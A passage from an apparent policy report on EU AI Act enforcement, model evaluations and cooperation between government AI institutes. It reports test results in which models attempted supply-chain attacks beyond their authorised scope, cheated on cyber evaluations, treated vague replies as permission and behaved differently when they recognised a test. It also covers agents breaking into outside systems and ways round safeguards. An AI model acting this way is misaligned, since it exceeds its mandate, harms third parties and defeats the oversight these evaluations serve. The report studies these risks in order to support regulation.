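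GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These figures undercount attacks, since some runs reached their limit while the model was still preparing one. However, customers should not expect a rate as high as 29.2%, because Souly and colleagues wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it.

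In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it made a full attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the instructions included one more sentence, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Companies that use such agents could add a similar sentence at no cost, but 8% is still far too high for an action that could harm thousands of people.

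GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission in 82% of the runs in these scenarios. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of the runs it took this as approval. This result depends on the set-up as well as the model, because a human supervisor might have refused. A second version in which the supervisor says no would show whether the model only misreads vague answers or also ignores a clear refusal.

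OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may be more careful in everyday work and more reckless when it is stuck on a hard problem. But a provider that could choose which test to publish could make either model look safer.

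The EU capacity should therefore use several kinds of scenario, keep some of them secret from providers, and describe the scenarios used alongside every rate it reports. It should also expect to find misbehaviour. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested tried to cheat in at least some of its cyber evaluations, by doing something forbidden or out of scope to reach the goal. Axios reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

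### When a model recognises the test

All these results depend on the model behaving in a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it behave differently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure this awareness. Evaluators can count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, or ask it to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The first method misses cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it. The second may overstate awareness, since a model may recognise a test when asked but not notice it while working.

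A third method looks at signals inside the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports signs that models recognised they were being tested in about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. In another evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. The tests differ, so these figures do not show how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

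A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a result in either direction. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reconstruction of the July incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct. GPT-6 Astra sometimes used signs of a simulation as a reason to attack. Not all of these signs were real, and it once called a 64-character code artificial because it had counted 63 characters.

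A model can also cause harm when it believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic reports that in all the break-ins it found in its own records, Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access.

Making tests more realistic is the obvious way to make them harder for models to recognise, but this has limits. Souly and colleagues gave the model that ran the simulation extra tools for details it kept getting wrong and let it correct its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra still recognised simulations so often that AISI left it out of the reconstruction. Some dangerous tasks look like tests because nobody yet gives such work to a model. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an agent in one of its test environments worked out the institute's name despite measures to prevent this.

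Researchers can also alter the internal signals linked to a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that this brings the model's behaviour closer to what it does in real use. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models rarely get. Training against misbehaviour does not solve the problem either. When OpenAI trained a model to avoid hidden misconduct, the model misbehaved less in tests but became more aware of its situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

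Evaluators should sometimes decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. It would be sensible for the EU capacity to give little weight to good behaviour in a test that the model recognised. Bad behaviour should still count, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, because the model may also mistake a real situation for a test.

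Monitoring models after testing can catch some of what tests miss. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The institute concludes that control should depend more on gradual release and live monitoring than on testing beforehand.

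### Joining the evidence into one conclusion

It is better to assess each route to harm separately than to average the grades for capability, safeguards and behaviour. An average would be misleading, because a good grade for behaviour does not make up for a safeguard that fails. For misuse, evaluators ask what the model can do and how hard it is to get past the safeguards. For harm that nobody asked for, they ask what the model can do, how often it oversteps its instructions, and what would stop it when it does.

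Suppose the capacity tests a coding model whose provider claims, as described earlier, that attackers need at least 100 hours to get round its safeguards. The results below are invented.

| Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Without safeguards, the model took over a weakly defended test network in 18 of 20 attempts | High |
| Safeguards | Testers found a general way round them after 70 hours. The provider fixed it, and a further 150 hours of testing found nothing | Moderate |
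| Behaviour | The model overstepped its instructions in 6 of 500 simulated runs, but mentioned a possible test in 200 of them | Low |

A "high" rating could mean that the evaluators would be surprised if another competent team disagreed, and a "low" rating that they would not be. The behaviour result gets the lowest rating despite having the most runs, because extra runs do not help if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. If five of the six violations came from the 300 runs in which the model did not mention being tested, the rate in those runs would be 1.7%, compared with 1.2% overall, and the true rate in real use could be even higher.

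The conclusion might then read as follows:

*With its safeguards removed, the model could help attackers take over weakly defended networks (high confidence). The safeguards would probably stop casual users, but our tests support an average of only 50 hours of skilled work to get round them, half of what the provider claims (moderate confidence). An agent based on this model will occasionally exceed its instructions, and we cannot say how often (low confidence). We therefore consider the risk from ordinary chat use low, but do not consider the model safe to run unsupervised with open internet access.*

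Most readers need the last sentence most, and it is narrower than "safe" or "unsafe". It applies only to the version tested, with the same filters switched on. If the provider later relaxed the filters for business customers, the capacity would repeat the safeguard test first. If the provider gave the model new tools or longer tasks, the capacity would also have to retest the model's behaviour.

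## From evaluation report to enforcement

An evaluator's conclusion that a model is not safe to run unsupervised has no legal effect by itself. The company can change the model, argue with the evaluator or do nothing. Only the European Commission can order a change or impose a fine. Before it does either, the AI Office has to learn of the finding, check it and connect it to a duty in the AI Act.

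### How a finding reaches the AI Office

Measure 7.4 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluations along with the Model Report, as the European Commission notes in the Action Plan. The Office can then check the company's claims against the testers' findings. If the company claims that its safeguards hold but the outside testers describe getting around them quickly, the Office can spot the contradiction without running any tests itself.

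The word "available" leaves a gap, because there is no report to hand over if an evaluator presents its results only in a video call or if its contract ends before it finishes writing. The planned EU capacity could close this gap for its own work by writing a report after every evaluation, including any that the company breaks off.

Measure 7.4 does not apply to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. But the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to document its evaluation results and any external adversarial testing. The AI Office can request this documentation, and according to Christoph, non-signatories can expect to supply more detail than signatories.

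A company's description of a test is still not the evaluator's own report, which the Office has to request. That is difficult if the Office does not know the report exists. An open question would solve most of this problem. For example, the Office could ask Meta to list every outside organisation that has tested the model and attach what each one wrote. Meta would risk a fine if it left one out.

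Findings can also reach the Office without the company's help. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two channels for reporting model providers, including a whistleblower tool that takes anonymous reports from contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider. An external tester who notices that a bad result is missing from the Model Report could probably use this tool.

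The other channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Uuk warned that these companies may be afraid to complain, because the provider could give them worse access or charge them more. He wanted the Commission to keep their identities confidential by default, but the final implementing regulation has no explicit rule on this.

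### The Commission's powers and what triggers them

The Commission's powers over model providers grow more severe from one article of the Act to the next, but it does not have to use them all in order.

| Step | Trigger | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | Nothing formal yet, since an alert is not a decision |
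| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs information to assess compliance | Ask for more time, giving reasons |
| Regulatory evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks | Raise objections to the experts |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission considers them necessary and appropriate | Offer commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to give information or access | See the file, reply to the preliminary findings, go to court |

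A qualified alert from the Scientific Panel must set out the facts and the Panel's reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on it. An alert is useful mainly because it gives the AI Office a good reason to evaluate the model immediately, without first showing that the provider's documents are insufficient. The Panel could base an alert on an external evaluator's report if its members had seen the report. They can ask the Commission to obtain information from the provider.

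The Commission can request information without suspecting a violation. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information sought and a deadline, and must warn of possible fines. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Mondaq, however, describes interviews and inspections of premises as powers over AI systems that the Office supervises, not over models. In a case about a model, the Office may therefore have to rely mostly on written answers.

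The AI Office must consult the AI Board before a regulatory evaluation, but it does not need the Board's consent. The European Commission can then appoint experts and request access to the model. An external evaluator's report could lead the Office to evaluate a model even if the Panel had not sent a qualified alert, because such an alert is not the only possible reason for an evaluation.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a risk only if a regulatory evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so a report from an outside evaluator is not enough for such an order. The article does not set the same condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, but the Commission would have trouble defending a recall if its own experts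 had never tested the model.

The provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, such as adding a filter and having it retested every three months. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition investigations, which companies often settle through commitments without a formal finding that they broke the law.

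In an emergency, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) of a breach. The measures can include preventing a model from being made available on the market, which is the closest the EU comes to a power to stop a release. Uuk wanted the regulation to state explicitly that the power also covers models already on sale, and to let the Commission use it after proceedings begin, but the final version does neither.

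### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For smaller providers the cap is €15 million, which is 5% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €300 million.

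The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The Commission must also consider commitments the provider made under the Code. The same cap applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, according to Mondaq.

A fine of three per cent of turnover is about eleven days of revenue, so losing the EU market could cost a large company more. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earned a fifth of it in the EU, about eight weeks without EU sales would cost it €600 million, as much as the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that, for AI systems, he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-off penalty.

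A company that keeps ignoring an order is a harder problem. Uuk pointed out that the Act and the draft regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a breach continues, but that neither specifies when the Commission may impose them or how high they can be. The final regulation still mentions these payments without specifying either.

### What the provider can do before a decision

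Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its reply may run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count towards the limit, so the provider can attach the results of its own tests.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document the Commission cites, with other parties' trade secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see much more, usually the full documents, but must not share them with their client. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel.

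If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the provider misled it or broke a binding commitment, or if the model now poses a significantly different risk.

The European Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach was continuous. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. If a breach ended in June 2028, the Commission would therefore have until June 2033, or June 2038 at the latest if it kept investigating. The evidence should usually still be available then, because signatories must keep a model's documentation for at least ten years after its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

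### A safeguard that fails after 12 hours

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion releases a model in March 2028. Its Model Report claims that attackers would need at least 100 hours of skilled work on average to find a general way around the safeguards against hacking. As a signatory of the Code, the company also sends the AI Office a report from an external evaluator, whose testers found such a way after 12 hours using a version of the model from February.

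With this report alone, the Office can ask the company to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as a filter the company added after the test. The Office can also send a formal request under Article 91 for the company's own test results, a list of changes since February, and written confirmation that the figure of 100 hours applies to the model on sale. The confirmation matters because a misleading reply to a formal request is a separate ground for a fine. It is less clear that this ground covers a wrong figure in a Model Report sent under a voluntary code.

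The Office could also show the report to the Scientific Panel or invite the company to a structured dialogue. If the company then repaired the filter and had it retested within a month, the public would be safer much sooner than after a long legal case. I expect most early cases to end this way.

To impose a fine, the Office would have to establish several things itself, starting with whether the weakness exists in the version on sale, since the evaluator tested an earlier one.

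The Office would also have to rule out luck. Even if the true average were 100 hours, testers would succeed within 12 hours about 11% of the time, again assuming a constant chance of success per hour. Suppose two new teams, appointed under Article 92 and not told the original method, succeeded after 20 and 15 hours. Together with the first success, that would make three in 47 hours, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the company's claim were true.

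A bypass also matters only if it gives attackers something useful. The experts would have to check whether the model's answers help with a real attack, or whether the model is too weak at hacking for the safeguard to matter much.

Even then, a weak safeguard is not automatically a breach of Article 55, because no safeguard is unbreakable. The Office would have to show that the company left too much risk in place or failed to assess it properly. It would also have to show intent or negligence. The external report would be most useful for this, because the company had it when it claimed 100 hours. The report is better evidence of what the company knew than of how strong the safeguard is.

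The company would receive the Commission's preliminary findings in October at the earliest, assuming it had a month to answer the request, the experts needed a month to start and three months to test, and the Commission spent two months on the findings. By then the company might have replaced the model, but it could still face a fine for the months when the weak version was on sale.

### Whether the evidence would hold up in court

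A company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The courts leave the Commission some room for judgement on complex technical questions, but check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete.

The Commission has lost a large case over a technical test before. In 2009 it fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for rebates it considered unfair to competitors. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, partly because of errors in the Commission's analysis of whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. An AI company could similarly challenge the number of test runs, the choice of tasks or the scoring in an evaluation.

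Reproducibility is the best defence against such attacks, but it is difficult to achieve with AI models. Results vary between attempts, so a screenshot of one dangerous answer proves little about how often the model gives it. Providers also update and retire their models. The Commission should therefore try to have the provider preserve the exact version tested, for instance by making this a condition of access. If the Commission has the provider switch off its logging during the evaluation, the Commission's own logs may be the only complete record, and the provider's lawyers will look for gaps in them.

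A provider needs to see a test to contest it fairly, but the test is then of little use on the provider's next model. As a compromise, the access rules let the provider's outside experts examine the full test but not pass it on. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would do more harm than good. But the more a fine depends on a secret test, the harder it will be to justify withholding that test. It would be safer to assume that any test used in a case cannot be reused, and to keep others in reserve.

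Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant access to them. An external evaluator should know this before it sends anything to the Commission. The capacity could protect its methods by keeping the test questions in a separate annex, which the Commission would request only if it needed it.

Better tests will not settle every dispute. Martino Lena argues that deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation is partly a value judgement, which providers often present as a technical one. Her example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra although the company had found the model's reasoning harder to monitor. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements, and that providers explain what they decided at each one. A company that had explained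 its standard in advance would find it harder to defend itself in court with a different one, though its decisions could still be wrong.

### Whether evaluators would still write frankly

If an external report can lead to a fine of €600 million, the company's lawyers will want to read it before anyone else does. They might ask the evaluator to replace "we got around the safeguards in 12 hours" with "we identified opportunities for improvement". The company might also ask the evaluator narrower questions, or prefer to hear the worst results by phone rather than in writing. An evaluator that hopes to test the company's next model has a reason to agree.

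Uuk warned that experts whom the Commission appoints might write favourable assessments to improve their chances of a job with a provider. He recommended barring them from working for providers for 12 months after their appointment, but the final regulation has no such ban.

A vague report is of little use to the company, because it does not help show compliance and may prompt the AI Office to ask more questions. A frank report followed by prompt repairs is good evidence that the company took the risk seriously. Evaluators also have reputations to protect. If a model causes serious harm a month after a reassuring report, the Office will want to know what the evaluators found.

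Aviation and financial auditing have dealt with this problem in opposite ways. In European aviation, authorities generally do not prosecute unintentional breaches that they learn about only through mandatory or voluntary safety reports, because pilots and mechanics would otherwise stop reporting mistakes. Financial auditors, by contrast, must tell the supervisor about certain serious breaches at banks, insurers and listed companies, and doing so in good faith does not violate their duty of confidentiality. This makes it harder for a client to ask them to stay silent.

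The AI Office could treat external evaluation reports as leads and base fines on its own tests, which it would probably need in court anyway. It could also announce that it will normally not seek a fine for a weakness that a company reported promptly and repaired within a set time. A company that hid or rewrote a finding would lose this protection. Companies might abuse such a policy by releasing models carelessly and fixing them later, so it should not cover serious harm that has already happened.

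A standard report form would also help. It could require the evaluator to state the version tested, the hours spent, the most serious result and any access the company refused. An evaluator could still soften the language around these facts, but any omission would be obvious.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with requests for information. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. Reports date the requests to either 24 August or 29 August. The earlier date fits better because Borak reported them on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

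It is unclear how many of these companies had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq describes one set of requests on safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and a separate set on copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies. The Commission has not named the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it did not contact every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

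Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because companies do not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but Mondaq describes these requests to model providers as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55.

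The next requests concerned the incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen discussed these incidents with the Scientific Panel on 9 October. According to Punto Informatico, the AI Office then sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, following the Panel's advice. The article does not mention a qualified alert, so the Panel may have influenced the investigation without using its formal power to issue one.

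The Commission may soon go further and open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to do so that month, or in January at the latest. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

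These cases could be decided on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, before anyone examines the technical evidence. That question is unsettled, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised it again in October. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU, which would strengthen its claim to jurisdiction.

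The cases began with incidents that the companies themselves had disclosed, so they are not a test of Measure 7.4. It is still unknown how the AI Office would respond to an external report that contradicts a company's claims.

People also disagree about how quickly the Commission should use its powers. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that co-signed an open letter on the subject, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Pressure from the United States may make the Commission more cautious. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

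Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests that opening a case early can be useful even if a fine takes much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, within months of gaining its powers over large platforms, and Christoph believes this made other platforms take the rules more seriously. But the Commission took until December 2025 to fine X €120 million. At the same pace, proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that began in January 2027 would not lead to a fine until January 2029.

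## Dividing the work with government AI institutes

The AI Office can also learn about models from government AI institutes, which are state bodies that study and test advanced AI but usually cannot regulate it. France and Germany each have one, and some institutes already test the models that the planned EU capacity would test. If the institutes and the EU capacity all ask the same company for access in the weeks before a release, they will compete for the time of the same few engineers and may run much the same tests.

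### Four institutes in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record. *Looking Ahead* (2025), a University of Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, notes that AISI's purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety and that it had evaluated 16 models by March 2025. It has about 250 people and formal partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*. AISI cannot order a company to do anything, and Britain has no law comparable to the AI Act, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. AISI publishes detailed reports on individual models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, but its partnerships did not give it access to Mythos 5.1.

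The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and put more weight on national security and American competitiveness (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial models, and it also works by agreement. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and has renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

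In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Few other evaluators have such good access, but CAISI publishes little of what it finds. One of its public reports, from autumn 2025, covers models by China's DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI did not need the company's consent.

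France's INESIA brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state office that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 has eleven projects, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA*. One is to supply evaluation tools to the 16 or more French regulators that apply the AI Act. Another is to collect methods and test data on systemic risks, because outsiders generally have to rely on what providers say about the risks of hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

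INESIA has no power over model providers, and by December 2026 it did not appear to have published an evaluation of an unreleased frontier model. Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, gave one reason in Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*. He thinks developers become interested in talking to evaluators who have their own test benches, and that evaluation will remain impossible if developers refuse to share information such as a model's weights. Inria has also launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports.

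The newest of the four is the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council approved it on 8 June 2026 and that the government announced on 31 August that it would be in Berlin. For now it is a "virtual" institution that borrows staff from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for security and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) for safety. It is to assess advanced models and advise the government, but it will not be a regulator. Its permanent legal form is undecided.

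DE-AISI is too new to have a testing record. Germany at first had no access to Mythos, although the BSI was in contact with Anthropic, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

### Testing by consent and testing by order

All four institutes depend on companies' consent to test unreleased models. According to Wählisch, an institute that discovers a dangerous capability cannot make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for another test, and if it criticises the company too harshly, it may not get the next model. Wählisch adds that the company can mention in its own report that a government tested the model and leave out what the government found.

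The AI Office can demand access to models and the Commission can order changes to them, but the Office has little experience of testing. Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it had not carried out any technical evaluations. The Office has since hired contractors to build tests, but it began enforcement with written questions.

The planned capacity would have no legal powers and, unless an experienced evaluator won the call, would start with no record that would make a company want its opinion. But it would be closer to the AI Office than any of the institutes are, and people disagree about whether that would help.

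### Whether closeness to the regulator costs access

Pralle and colleagues think that the German institute, DE-AISI, could lose the confidential access it needs if it is close to regulators. BNetzA is now the centre of AI Act enforcement in Germany, and in some circumstances it can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider. Suppose a company lets DE-AISI test an early version of a model, and the testers find a serious weakness. If BNetzA staff are present, the company may fear that its voluntary test will lead to an investigation. Pralle and colleagues propose sharing only general findings with the regulators, with nothing that identifies a developer.

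Bitkom, the German digital industry association, takes a similar view. It wants an institute that does research and leaves regulation to others. Bitkom represents technology companies, which have an interest in being tested by people who cannot get them fined, but the concern about access may still be valid.

The EU capacity could not adopt this remedy, because it is meant to give the AI Office reports that name the provider. If it passed on only general findings, it would fail at one of its five tasks.

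There is little evidence for the reply that providers cooperate because a regulator could otherwise compel them. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, a month after the Commission's powers took effect. But the US government had also lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models by then, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. OpenAI had offered the Commission a model months before anyone could compel it to, and AISI, which has no power to compel providers, got access to Mythos Preview when the EU did not.

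The American case supports the reply better, though indirectly. CAISI's tests are voluntary, but it belongs to a government that can badly hurt a company. AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that in June 2026 that government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos, and that the company took the model offline until the order was lifted at the end of the month. A company facing that kind of power has good reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. CAISI's closeness to state power does not seem to have kept it from getting models without safeguards.

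The fear of disclosure should also matter less in the EU than in Germany. Signatories of the Code must pass on available external reports wherever the evaluator is based, so a company would gain little by using a London evaluator to keep a bad result from EU regulators, unless its contract kept the report confidential. However, a company that chose the EU capacity could lose control over information that never reaches a report, such as early drafts, remarks by its engineers and tests of versions it later abandoned.

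The capacity could therefore keep most of its access by promising to give the AI Office only the final report. The promise would need an exception for imminent serious harm, which the contract should define before the test starts. Some companies would still prefer an evaluator with weaker ties to the regulator, and the capacity would have to win them over with better tests.

### The International Network and its joint tests

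The institutes already compare methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name at the end of 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Germany is not yet a member but has signalled that DE-AISI should join.

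The AI Office holds the EU's seat. The capacity would not have its own seat, but the Office could bring the capacity's testers to meetings and joint exercises. The EU's seat gives it a say in methods but does not appear to give it any right to see what AISI or CAISI finds in an unreleased model.

The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, a pilot, members ran the same tests on an open model from Meta to see how well their results matched. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain with the EU taking part, covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and automatic grading still needed human checks.

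*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the third exercise, which dealt with agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The exercise aimed to work out how to test agents, so it provides little evidence about which models are dangerous. AISI lists the European Commission among the participants but not the United States, which is also missing from the Australian list for the language test.

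The United States is still a member of the Network, and CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. But NIST (2026) states that CAISI will use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", so European members should not assume that it will share results for the common good.

In July 2026 members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another model, grades the answers. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to score every model's answers by the same rules but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. It also recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

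This would help the capacity in its first months, when quick automated tests are the easiest to run. But the guidance does not cover safeguard tests, tests of how models tend to behave, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. These are the areas where two competent teams are most likely to disagree. Members plan to address agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

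### The Oxford proposal and what has changed

Thurnherr and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for dividing the work between the AI Office and AISI. They distinguish four levels of engagement:

- collaboration, in which both bodies work on one problem together
- coordination, in which each adapts its work to the other's to avoid duplication
- communication, in which they exchange information without expecting the other to change anything
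- separation, in which each works alone because the matter is too sensitive, the priorities differ or cooperation would cost too much

How closely the EU body and a government AI institute should work together depends on the task. They could jointly test models that are already on sale, since little about those models is secret, and recognise each other's results. They would coordinate on who evaluates which models. For pre-release tests that touch on national security, the researchers recommend that the two bodies work separately, because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely.

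They also suggest dividing the work according to each body's strengths. AISI would lead on new test methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office would focus on standardising evaluations, building them into regulation and supporting outside evaluators. They single out AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as useful to the Office.

Several facts in the brief are out of date. The AI Office has since appointed the Lead Scientific Adviser it was looking for, the Code of Practice is no longer a draft, and the American partner has a new name and mission. The researchers expected a British AI bill, but Britain still had no comparable regulation in July 2026. Their assessment of the Office's experience may have been a little harsh even when they wrote it, given the EU's part in the language test of February 2025.

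A larger change is the number of bodies involved. The brief covers only two, but the EU now also has two national institutes, and the capacity would add another evaluator. The four levels still work, but the AI Office can no longer settle the division of labour with London alone. The reasons for keeping some pre-release tests separate have, if anything, become stronger since the American restrictions of 2026.

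### Repeating, relying or specialising

The capacity could repeat its partners' tests, rely on their results, or specialise in some risks and use partners' results for the others. The table compares these options for ten models a year, using the earlier estimate of €8.25 million in fixed costs plus €650,000 per model. The last two columns are based on three assumptions: the capacity repeats a fifth of its partners' tests as a check, it covers two of the four main risks in full if it specialises, and costs fall in proportion to the number of tests.

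| | Repeat everything | Rely on partners | Specialise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €14.75 million | €9.55 million | €12.15 million |
| Burden on providers | Highest, with a full test by each body | Lowest | Moderate |
| Secrecy rules | The capacity needs only the provider's consent | Provider and partner government must both agree to share | Both must agree for half of the risks |
| If a partner withholds results | Little is lost | Most of the evidence is lost | Evidence on two risks is lost |

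Relying on partners saves only about a third of the cost, because the EU capacity would still need secure premises, computers and people who can build and understand tests. It could cut some of these resources too, but its staff would then struggle to notice a partner's mistake.

Repeating a test can be worthwhile. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network, which left a range of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If a second team had used the same set-up and also got 3 out of 10, the combined range would have narrowed to about 12% to 54%. A second team that designed its own test would not narrow the range in this way, but it might discover that the first result depended on one unusual network.

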